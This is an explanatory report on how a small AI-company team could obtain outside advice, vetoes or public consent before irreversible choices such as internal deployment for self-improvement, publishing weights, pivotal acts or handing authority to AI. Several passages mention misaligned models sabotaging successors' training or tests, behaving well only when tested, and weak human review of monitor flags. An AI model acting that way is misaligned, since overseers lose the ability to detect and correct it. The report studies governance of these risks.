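# What outside input a small team should seek before an irreversible AI decision

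## The decisions and the forms of outside input

A handful of companies build frontier models, AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and a few people inside each company make the largest decisions about them. Suppose a dozen such people have a model that finished training last week. It designs and runs experiments well enough to speed up the building of its successor, and they must decide this month whether to use it that way. They control the model and the computers it runs on, so they could decide in one meeting and tell nobody.

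The case is barely hypothetical. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showing that the share of the company's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August. Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI models help build more capable models, which then do the same. In this report, the small team means the people who can in practice make such a choice alone. Outside input is any information, judgement, consent or refusal they get from people who do not answer to them. How much of it they need depends first on how much of the choice they could later reverse.

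### What makes a decision irreversible

Every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, Sunstein (2008) gives the example of someone who plays tennis instead of working and can't get that afternoon back. Sunstein, a legal scholar, also doubts that a clear line separates reversible acts from irreversible ones. People can restore even a lost forest if they spend enough, so the useful question is how much reversal would cost. Permanence alone doesn't justify special care, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but matters little to most people.

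An irreversible decision is a choice whose main effects nobody could later undo with a bearable amount of money, time or effort. Restricting the definition to main effects excludes trivial choices, such as playing tennis. Reversibility is a matter of degree and can change with time. A mistake that takes a week's work to correct in March may be impossible to correct by autumn. Compensation does not count as undoing. Sunstein observes that people who mourn an extinct species do not think of it as equal to a sum of money. The same is true of deaths in an epidemic or a country's loss of self-government.

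### Five decisions

The mildest case is releasing a model to the public through the company's own servers, where customers send requests but never receive the model itself. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer who hosts a model can monitor how people use it, cut off an abuser, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. The company keeps these powers for as long as it alone holds the model. It can reverse the release, but it may not be able to undo everything users did in the meantime. If a user breaks into a hospital's records, withdrawing the model the next day does not make the records private again. The risk of lasting harm therefore depends largely on how much damage users could do before anyone notices.

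Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, by contrast, lets anyone download a copy. The company loses all of those powers over that copy, so it cannot reverse its decision after the first download. Nobody can roll back all the copies or make sure that they all receive safety updates, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

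Yet publishing a model may change less than its irreversibility suggests. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that the best open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the lag holds, somebody else will probably publish a comparable model within about a year, so publishing now would mainly bring that date forward. Those months could still matter a great deal to people who have to patch software or prepare for a biological attack. But a team deciding whether to publish should ask what difference its own release would make, as well as whether it could take the files back.

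The dozen people's own question concerns internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. On the first day, the company can reverse this as easily as a release through servers, by switching the model off. Later, it may also have to undo what the model has made. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could corrupt its successor's training data or sabotage the tests, so that the successor has the same flaw and greater abilities. To fix this, the company would have to throw away everything the model had touched and go back to an earlier version.

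It can only do that if it finds the problem. Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research say that Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. They add that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

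How long such a mistake stays correctable depends on how fast AI systems built by AI would improve. Chan and colleagues study this using the returns to research effort, *r*, which compares how fast automated research labour grows with how fast new improvements become harder to find. Progress slows if *r* is below 1, holds steady at 1, and accelerates above 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI give central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after AI had taken over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, research would move ten times faster than today within about a year and a half.

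Those assumptions are very uncertain. A shortage of computing power for experiments might slow the whole process, and a single training run can take three months or more. The dozen people probably have time, perhaps a lot of it, to change their minds after they start, but with each new generation they would have less time and more to undo.

A pivotal act is a single action, taken with powerful AI, that is meant to make a lasting change to the world's situation, for instance by preventing anyone from building dangerous AI. It would fail if rivals could undo it within a year, so the team can drop the plan before it acts but can take back almost nothing afterwards. Pivotal acts may still differ in how much they fix in place. The essay *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* recommends ending the period of acute danger first and making no lasting decisions about the future until the time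 pressure has gone. That would settle one thing and leave the rest open, but whether a small team may settle even that for everybody is disputed, on grounds of consent as much as consequences.

The last case is handing lasting authority to an AI system. The model then makes decisions that people would still make if it only did research for them, such as approving the next training run, a release, or looser supervision of itself. The company's directors could formally withdraw this authority at any time. Chan and colleagues explain that this may not help much, because people who take less part in the research lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find what has gone wrong. The handover stays reversible while competent people keep in practice and can still shut the system out, but it could become irreversible without anyone noticing.

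### Whether waiting is reversible

If the dozen people decide against using the model this month, some losses from that choice are irreversible too. Sunstein warns that irreversibility may lie "on all sides" of a problem. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how the father of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later. For patients in that position, the harm from a delayed treatment is as permanent as the harm from an accident. A company that waits can also lose its place to competitors. Pistillo and colleagues quote developers who expect that an early advantage could compound into a durable lead once models help to build their successors.

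Even so, a team that waits can usually still take the step later, and economists call the value of keeping that choice open option value. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, argues in *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) that where a failure would be unrecoverable, people should fear the consequences of acting more than those of not acting. That seems right when the team is weighing a delay against a disaster. The argument is weaker when a less careful rival would take the same step within weeks, because the team would still be delayed and its restraint may prevent little harm.

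### What outsiders can supply

Some of what the dozen people lack is factual information, such as whether the new model cheats when it believes nobody is watching, and whether it would speed up research by a tenth or by a factor of ten. Outside specialists may know methods that the company's staff do not, and they have less reason to accept an early answer. But much of the evidence about automated research exists only inside the companies, as Chan and colleagues point out, so outsiders can answer such questions only after the team gives them access.

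How much danger is acceptable is a value judgement about what people may risk for what gain, and facts alone cannot decide it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, until their calculations convinced them it would not. Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance would probably have been too high. Physics cannot determine that limit, and a machine-learning researcher is no more entitled to set it than a nurse is.

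Consent is a separate form of input, and only the people at risk, or someone they have authorised, can give it. A team might correctly guess what the public would accept and still not have the public's agreement, just as a surgeon may be right about an operation the patient never agreed to. Saunders notes that the Manhattan Project kept most of Congress in the dark. Amodei writes that "society must have a say in how this technology is used", which could mean anything from a survey to a binding vote.

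Outside input can also check the team's motives. The dozen people have shares, careers and years of work at stake. Saunders says that, at a minimum, people without a conflict of interest should take part in such a decision. He thinks the problem goes beyond money, because people who have put great effort into building something and making it safe cannot be trusted to think critically about how it might go wrong. An outsider can check motives without knowing anything the team doesn't, as long as they have nothing to gain and the company cannot dismiss them.

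### How much power outsiders hold

Outsiders who supply the same thing can have very different amounts of power over the result. Those with the least power are only informed of the plan, though they can still object in public or go to the government. Advisers give an opinion that the team has to hear but may ignore. Outsiders with a veto can stop a step but cannot order one. Those with the most power make the decision, and the team has to carry it out.

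Decision-makers can easily ignore advice or never receive it. When OpenAI drew up its preparedness framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities, a Safety Advisory Group was to advise on whether a model was safe enough to deploy, but by Saunders's account the chief executive could override it. He adds that the company could have fired any employee in the group who dissented, so this was hardly outside input. In 1945 scientists petitioned President Truman to offer Japan terms of surrender before using the bomb, but the petition went to James F. Byrnes for delivery and never reached the president. A veto is harder to ignore, but its holder can only prevent a reckless release and can do nothing about a harmful delay.

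Proposals that sound like rivals often differ in only one of these respects. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work in the company with access close to an employee's. In November he outlined a law that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the waiting period. Häggström (2026) quotes the passage in full in a critical post, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The evaluators and the agency would look for much the same things, technical facts and signs that the company can be trusted, but the evaluators would inspect and report, whereas the agency could delay that use of the model. Saunders wants independent parties to review the written case for any risky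 step, which is the same kind of help given as advice.

Two forms of input can also have the same power over a decision but offer different help. A panel of machine-learning specialists and a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people chosen by lot, might both give the dozen people advice that they are free to reject. The specialists can tell them what the model is likely to do, while the citizens can tell them what risk seems tolerable in return for what benefit. A team that asks either group the other's question will get a poor answer.

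### Who decides in late 2026

Companies still make most of these decisions. Pistillo and colleagues find that senior staff, such as chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, still make the consequential ones, even where AI now does most of the work and much of the checking. As recently as April 2025, Apollo Research wrote in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the governance of internal deployment "appears absent".

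That has begun to change, mostly through promises. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Bills before Congress would go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that requires testing, audits and embedded evaluators and limits the speed of self-improvement, though he rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

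Anthropic now has its own rule on the exact question the dozen people face. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström calculates that this adds up to 84 days over six generations of models, which he considers a hopelessly small delay when the company could abandon the project instead. Anthropic chose the length itself, as an experiment. Amodei did not specify in the announcement whom the company would ask during the wait or whether their answer would bind it.

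## Why a well-meaning team tends to act too soon

The dozen people in the example might all be honest and careful, and want only what is good for everyone, but they could still be the wrong people to decide alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, somebody will take it too often, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

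One example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, reportedly because he thought a few rabbits "could do little harm". Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint made no difference because it took only one optimist to do it. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

### How the curse works

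Bostrom and colleagues start with a group of actors who can each take the same action without the others' agreement. Each wants to act only if the action would benefit the world overall, and its value is the same whoever takes it. Nobody knows that value, so each actor relies on a private estimate, equal to the true value plus a random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

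If the action is harmful, most of the actors will see that and hold back. But the action goes ahead if just one actor estimates its value to be above zero, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the winning bidder tends to be the one who most overrated the item. If each actor independently has a probability *p* of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that at least one of *N* actors does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

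Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so the harm is about the size of a typical error. An actor approves the action only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five, and 87% with twelve.

### Majorities and vetoes

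The five actors could agree to require majority approval before going ahead. Three of them would then have to make the same large mistake, and the chance of that is 3%.

They could also require all five to agree. That would almost eliminate harmful actions, but it would also block many good ones. If the true value is +1, each actor has a 16% chance of wrongly rejecting the action, and one rejection is enough to stop it, so the rule blocks the action 58% of the time.

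| Rule among five actors | Harmful action (−1) goes ahead | Good action (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may act | 58% | over 99.9% |
| One named person decides | 16% | 84% |
| Three must agree | 3% | 97% |
| Four must agree | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. A good proposal is more likely to be blocked when more people can veto it. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of ten fund managers who must all approve a grant. With the same errors as before, they would reject a good proposal 82% of the time.

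A supermajority rule, such as four out of five, falls between majority rule and unanimity. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, proposed one for geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which is so cheap that one country could do it alone. He derived the rule from the unequal harms of acting wrongly and failing to act. In the published version, Weitzman (2015) calls the work "frankly exploratory", but the reasoning applies easily to the table.

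If harmful and good proposals are equally common, requiring four votes instead of three prevents about 3 in 100 harmful actions but also 15 in 100 good ones. The stricter rule is worthwhile if the harm from a harmful action is more than about five times the benefit of a good one. Requiring five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if that ratio is above roughly 150. Such a ratio could be reasonable for a step that might kill millions of people, especially if refusing only postpones the benefit, but it is far too high for publishing a model a few months before somebody else publishes a similar one.

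### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone or block something alone, until the group no longer acts or refuses too often. They describe three ways to do this.

One remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning, which may help them find out who has made the mistake. But talking takes time, and the actors may not know who else is in the same position. Sometimes the disclosure is itself the dangerous act, as when scientists have to decide whether to reveal how to make a virus spread through the air. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same arguments.

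Another is for each actor to correct their own estimate. An actor's decision only matters if all the others have decided not to act. In that case the others probably have lower estimates, which is evidence that the actor's own is too high. So each actor should act only if their estimate is well above zero. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, gives a formula for the best threshold. If true values are spread around zero about as widely as the errors, the threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. With a threshold of 1, four actors in the worked example would take the harmful action about 9% of the time instead of 50%, and would still take the good one 94% of the time.

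*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses this reasoning to argue that the curse affects only naive people. But if everybody stays silent whatever they think, I learn nothing from their silence and should go back to trusting my own judgement. The post solves this problem by having people who favour acting do so only some of the time, at random. If 15 researchers are each considering whether to publish a risky paper, and their impressions are 75% accurate, one who likes the idea should publish with a probability of about 15%.

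On those figures, a harmful paper would still be published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% for naive researchers and less than 2% with a majority vote. Bostrom and colleagues also doubt that real people could do the calculation.

The remaining way is to change who decides without changing anyone's beliefs. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even an arbitrary rule helps. If only the tallest of the five may decide, the chance of a harmful action falls from 58% to 16%. More sensible rules are to follow existing laws and institutions, or to hold a majority vote. Actors who can't communicate can still ask themselves whether most of the others would approve.

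In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists did something like this when they agreed to stop experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms) until they could discuss the dangers. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on safety guidelines.

It is less clear who should get a vote, and Bostrom and colleagues leave the question open. They imagine three actors, two of whom favour an action that almost all of the millions of people affected oppose. A vote among the three would approve the action, and most people would think something had gone wrong.

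### When a majority can be trusted

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If every member is more likely than not to be right, and their votes are independent, the chance that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows. For example, each of the five actors is right 84% of the time, and a majority of them is right 97% of the time.

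A majority vote cancels out errors only to the extent that people make different ones, and a secret ballot doesn't guarantee that they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still go wrong together because they have the same evidence, concepts or methods. If half the variance of the five actors' errors came from a shared source, a majority would approve the harmful action 11% of the time instead of 3%. Shared errors would also weaken the original curse, lowering the chance that at least one actor goes ahead from 58% to 41%, because the five judgments would differ less.

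When all the members of a group rely on the same evidence, adding more voters can't make the group more reliable than that evidence. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, imagine that the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and every juror concludes that the person is guilty. They prove that as the jury grows, its reliability approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. If that probability is 90%, a thousand jurors will still be wrong about one time in ten.

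The dozen people all read the same test results. If their model behaves well only when it detects a test, a hundred more people reading those results would probably be fooled too. One outsider who runs different tests could help more than several who review the company's tests.

Shared incentives can be worse, because they push everybody in the same direction. Suppose that stock options and years of effort reduce each person's chance of being right to 40%. A majority of five would then be right only 32% of the time. Adding colleagues with the same stake would lower that percentage further, while making the team more confident.

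A team in a hurry may consult several AI models instead, which is quick and keeps the secret within the team, but the models may make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors were so similar that their nine votes contained about as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimated that panels of people provided the equivalent of roughly twice as many independent votes as the models did.

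Those models date from 2024 and 2025, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, while the best single model scored 91%. Both findings come from questions with known answers, and models might differ more about an open-ended decision.

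Disagreement among advisers, on the other hand, is less alarming than it looks. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that if 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent 61% of the time. A team shouldn't dismiss a panel just because it is divided, and should be more suspicious when advisers with similar backgrounds all agree.

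### When only one team can act

If nobody else has the dozen people's model and they decide as a single body, the curse doesn't apply to that one decision, and their chance of a mistake in the worked example is 16%. But the curse can arise again in several ways.

This happens most obviously among rivals. If five companies reach the same point and each decides for itself, the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is again 58%, even if they are all careful. Competition adds another motive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a developer believes its own safety work is better than its rival's. In the model, the worse the developer expects a catastrophe to be, the more reason it has to finish first.

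Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormous explosion, and vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was already working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. A team that justifies a risky step by what its rivals might do can misjudge the rivals as well as the risk.

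The curse can also affect a single team that decides the same question repeatedly. If the team decides against an irreversible step in March, it can reconsider in April, but a yes is final. If its errors were independent each month, five monthly decisions would carry the same 58% chance of a wrong yes as five separate teams. In practice the chance would be lower, because the same people tend to repeat the same errors and may learn something between votes. Still, a team that has decided against a step should have to produce new evidence before it votes again.

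Choosing advisers can have the same effect. A team that asks five outsiders and follows whichever one approves lets the most optimistic of them decide. The team may do this honestly, since people naturally respect the judgement of those who agree with them. How a team chooses its advisers can therefore matter as much as how many it has.

The team is also self-selected. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people lack the means to take an action only because they judged it a bad idea and so never developed them. A researcher who thought frontier models were too dangerous to build is unlikely to be on the team. The model of the unilateralist's curse assumes that people's estimates of an action's value are unbiased, but a team of people who all chose to build the technology probably starts out too favourable to it.

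### Has acting alone mostly done good?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. Much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access would presumably have voted against the leak.

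"The Unilateralist's Curse" replies that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that a wider vote, including outsiders, might have supported Ellsberg. It adds that the curse could have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. Scientists today win prizes for originality, so the curse may no longer have that benefit.

Hornbein (2020), in *The unilateralist's "curse" is mostly good*, thinks they concede too little. He lists people who did great good by acting alone, among them Harriet Tubman and Oskar Schindler. He argues that society already punishes dissent in many ways, from prison to lost promotions, and that a general rule of conformity would further obstruct progress. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons technology, he says people already understand the danger and should argue about the specific harm.

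Some commenters on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objected that new inventions can now have irreversible effects on the whole world. Another pointed out that every age could have said the same. One commenter questioned the examples, because Galileo and the Church, or Ellsberg and the officials he exposed, weren't all pursuing the same common good. The model of the unilateralist's curse doesn't describe such cases, so they are weak evidence against it.

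Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks institutions often deal with the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because many later stages of testing exist to catch the danger. A market also benefits from entrepreneurs who try things that most people think are worthless. He says the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

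Armstrong's argument depends on someone being able to correct the mistake later. Hornbein's argument that society can tolerate many bold failures if it can drop the bad ideas and keep the good ones largely depends on this too. An irreversible decision removes that protection, and the later stages of testing that Armstrong relies on hardly exist yet for a model that a company uses internally. The historical record is also a poor guide to the worst cases, because if a lone act had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it.

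This doesn't justify conformity in everything, because the case for tolerating lone dissent is much stronger when the dissent keeps a choice open. Stanislav Petrov, another of Hornbein's heroes, was the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. He acted alone, but to prevent an irreversible step. Similarly, an employee who tells a regulator about a dangerous training run gives more people a say in it. Publishing the model's weights in protest would be another irreversible decision made by one person.

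## Consent from the people put at risk

A vote among the right people would help the dozen people on the team make fewer mistakes, but it wouldn't answer someone who says the choice was never the team's to make. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people". That complaint would still apply even if all the companies' forecasts were right.

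The argument behind it runs as follows:

1. The decision puts everyone at grave risk.
2. People who put others at grave risk owe them a justification.
3. Good intentions are not a sufficient justification.
4. So a small team needs some form of public authorisation before it acts.

### Is everyone at grave risk?

Who is put at risk depends on the decision. Releasing a slightly better model through the company's servers mainly endangers the people whom its users might attack, but a failure in recursive self-improvement, a pivotal act or a handover of authority could reach people who have never used AI. Austin (2026) notes in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the companies themselves warn of a chance of human extinction.

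Suppose the decision carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction. Across eight billion people, that amounts to 800,000 expected deaths. The risk looks ordinary for each person because it is close to an American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. But road deaths happen one at a time and leave survivors who can sue the driver or lower the speed limit, while extinction would leave nobody to do either.

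If a developer says that the real danger is far smaller, outsiders need a way to check that factual claim, because the developer has a stake in the answer. A developer might also say that a rival would run the same risk anyway. This could be true, but every company in a race can say it, and it doesn't make the public any safer.

### Does ordinary innovation meet the same standard?

If people needed permission from everyone they endangered, nobody could drive. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson offers a more workable standard in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He holds that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger pedestrians, but pedestrians can drive too, and they depend on roads for food and ambulances. The law also makes drivers pass a test and carry insurance.

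Much dangerous innovation roughly meets this standard. Legislatures have set up agencies to approve new drugs and aircraft, even though nobody holds a referendum on each one. The inventors of the printing press and the web changed the world without asking anybody, but their inventions spread gradually, and neither inventor had warned that the invention might kill everyone.

So the consent argument doesn't need a special standard for AI, because even the usual kind of system barely exists for internal deployment. Austin writes that a handful of executives and officials make these decisions "without any form of political accountability". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building a joint safety body modelled on American brokers' self-regulatory body. Austin points out that a government agency oversees the brokers' body, but none would oversee the AI companies' version.

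The companies also decide how much risk to accept for the benefits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an interview that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. He may be right, but, as Austin replies, nobody elected him to make that choice.

People who would gain from AI haven't consented to a delay either. A patient waiting for a cure has a serious claim, and any fair decision has to count it. But that claim doesn't give the team the right to decide for everyone else. Similarly, a surgeon who could save five patients with one healthy person's organs still needs that person's permission.

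### Are good intentions enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was among the first to write about the dangers of superintelligent AI, argued in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) that programmers should not give their own values to an AI powerful enough to remake the world. He thought a few programmers had no special right to settle everyone's future, and he wanted to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind" or giving people a reason to fight over who would program the AI.

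Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposed that the AI should work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act where those wishes agreed. This would protect the public from the programmers' own preferences, but nobody would have asked the public. The programmers would still have to choose whose wishes to include, how to predict them, and when to switch the AI on.

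### Who could give permission?

If eight billion people were asked to accept a risk, about 8,000 would refuse even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of refusing. If every person had a veto, nobody could ever build anything risky, so permission has to come from institutions that represent many people.

No existing institution represents everyone. The United States government represents about 4% of the world's population. A treaty would cover far more people, but many of the governments signing it would not be accountable to their citizens. Using a chatbot also does not count as agreeing to the risks of the next one. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume mocked the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea.

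Future generations can't consent. Many of them would exist only because of the decision, since a large change in the world affects which people meet and have children together. People alive now can only act as trustees for them, which is a reason to leave them as many choices as possible.

A team can realistically obtain only something weaker than consent. It can give public notice, hear objections, and accept the decision of a body that the people at risk can influence and later replace. A citizens' assembly could advise that body, and the body could set its conditions before the team faces the decision.

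Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has asked how much permission AI developers need from society. In an interview with Derek Thompson, he compared AI to a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and said society has to work out how to govern such factories. If the comparison is right, the permission needed depends on the product. Ordinary law may be enough for scooters, but a company would need explicit permission for anything close to nuclear weapons.

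Clark has also warned against giving governments too much power over AI. In a June 2024 passage that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Clark said of such power that "we will not be able to take it back". Giving an agency the right to approve AI projects could therefore be irreversible too, which is a reason to give the agency narrow powers that expire unless the legislature renews them.

### How much participation is enough?

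Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that the study of human extinction relies too heavily on a moral outlook that few people share. They worry that people might justify extreme measures in the name of preventing a catastrophe, and they want more diverse researchers and democratic control over the field's policy recommendations. In a small team, someone who believes that the whole future is at stake can justify almost anything, and colleagues who share that belief are unlikely to object.

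In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), Johannes Himmelreich opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, partly because participation takes a lot of time and effort, and partly because it is often the wrong remedy for the injustices that motivate those calls. He would rather make the agencies and officials who already decide on the public's behalf more democratic.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Himmelreich is surely right that the public shouldn't have to vote on every chatbot, but his alternative depends on public officials who answer to voters, and the dozen people aren't public officials. The burden of participation is also a weaker objection for a rare decision that could affect everyone, since society would bear it only a few times.

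### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Developers would therefore need permission to start, and critics wouldn't have to prove that the danger was real.

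The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. For the scientific one, somebody would have to decide which scientists count, what level of risk is safe, and how many must agree. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a consensus was far away. Between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers surveyed, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. A fair test might require nine in ten researchers to put the risk below some very low limit. They should assess a particular design, because nobody can sensibly declare every possible superintelligence safe. The results should also show the answers of researchers paid by AI companies separately.

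Polls can measure public support, but their results are hard to interpret. Austin cites polls in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation, 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, and 63% favoured a pause in both AI development and data centre construction. The last figure doesn't show how many objected mainly to the data centres. None of the figures shows how people would respond to a specific proposal with known safeguards, and all of them come from the United States.

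A poll can't authorise anything, because the people who answer it can't attach conditions or hold anyone to them. A referendum or a vote in a legislature would come closer to consent, but if the danger is to the whole world, even a large majority in one country would leave out most of the people at risk. A treaty that many legislatures ratified after public debate would be a more convincing test, though it might take years, and one large country could refuse to sign.

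### The hardest case, a pivotal act

A team that carried out a pivotal act would put everyone at risk to remove what it saw as a greater danger. It would also have to override the people whose projects it stopped. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky explains why he thought such an act was necessary.

He expects that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. One careful developer can't prevent this by refusing to build it, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. So the leader must use its own AI to stop all the others while it is still ahead. His usual example is destroying the world's GPUs, the chips that companies use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this, and uses it to show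 roughly how powerful the act would have to be.

He also thought that governments were nowhere near considering any act strong enough to work, and that this would not change. If he was right, a team that waited for permission would not get it before somebody else's AI killed everyone.

The emergency exception to medical consent doesn't support Yudkowsky's position. Doctors may operate without consent on an unconscious patient who would otherwise die, because the patient can't answer, but a conscious adult may refuse even life-saving surgery. Humanity, like the conscious adult, can answer. Yudkowsky worried that it would answer wrongly, but people most need the right to refuse when someone powerful thinks they are wrong.

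The comparison with a patient who refuses surgery is imperfect, because the patient usually risks only their own life, while a government that refused to stop a deadly AI project would risk everyone's. It is acceptable to break down a neighbour's door to put out a fire that would burn the whole street. If the danger from the AI project were as certain and as close as a visible fire, the case for acting without permission would be strong.

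But the team would be relying on its own estimate. Suppose it believes that the chance of catastrophe is 50% if it waits and 10% if it acts. Acting then seems to benefit everyone greatly. But if the true chance from waiting is only 5%, acting doubles the danger. The errors and incentives that make a team act too soon would also affect this estimate. Several teams might also reach the same conclusion and try to stop one another.

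Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, criticised this kind of plan in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), two months before *AGI Ruin* appeared. He describes people who want an "aligned" team to shut down all other projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". He argues that the intention harms an institution long before anyone acts on it. Staff who expect their employer to take control of the world's AI have good reason to fear one another and to compete for command. Outsiders become less willing to cooperate, and rivals have more reason to race.

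Critch proposes an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). He accepts that the world may need to change course, but thinks it could do so through "multiple acts across multiple persons and institutions". For instance, one company might demonstrate a danger, a government might then start inspecting data centres, and several countries might later agree on limits. He admits that this takes more coordination, but expects it to involve less extreme risks. This approach also partly meets the demand for consent, because somebody outside the original team has to agree at each stage.

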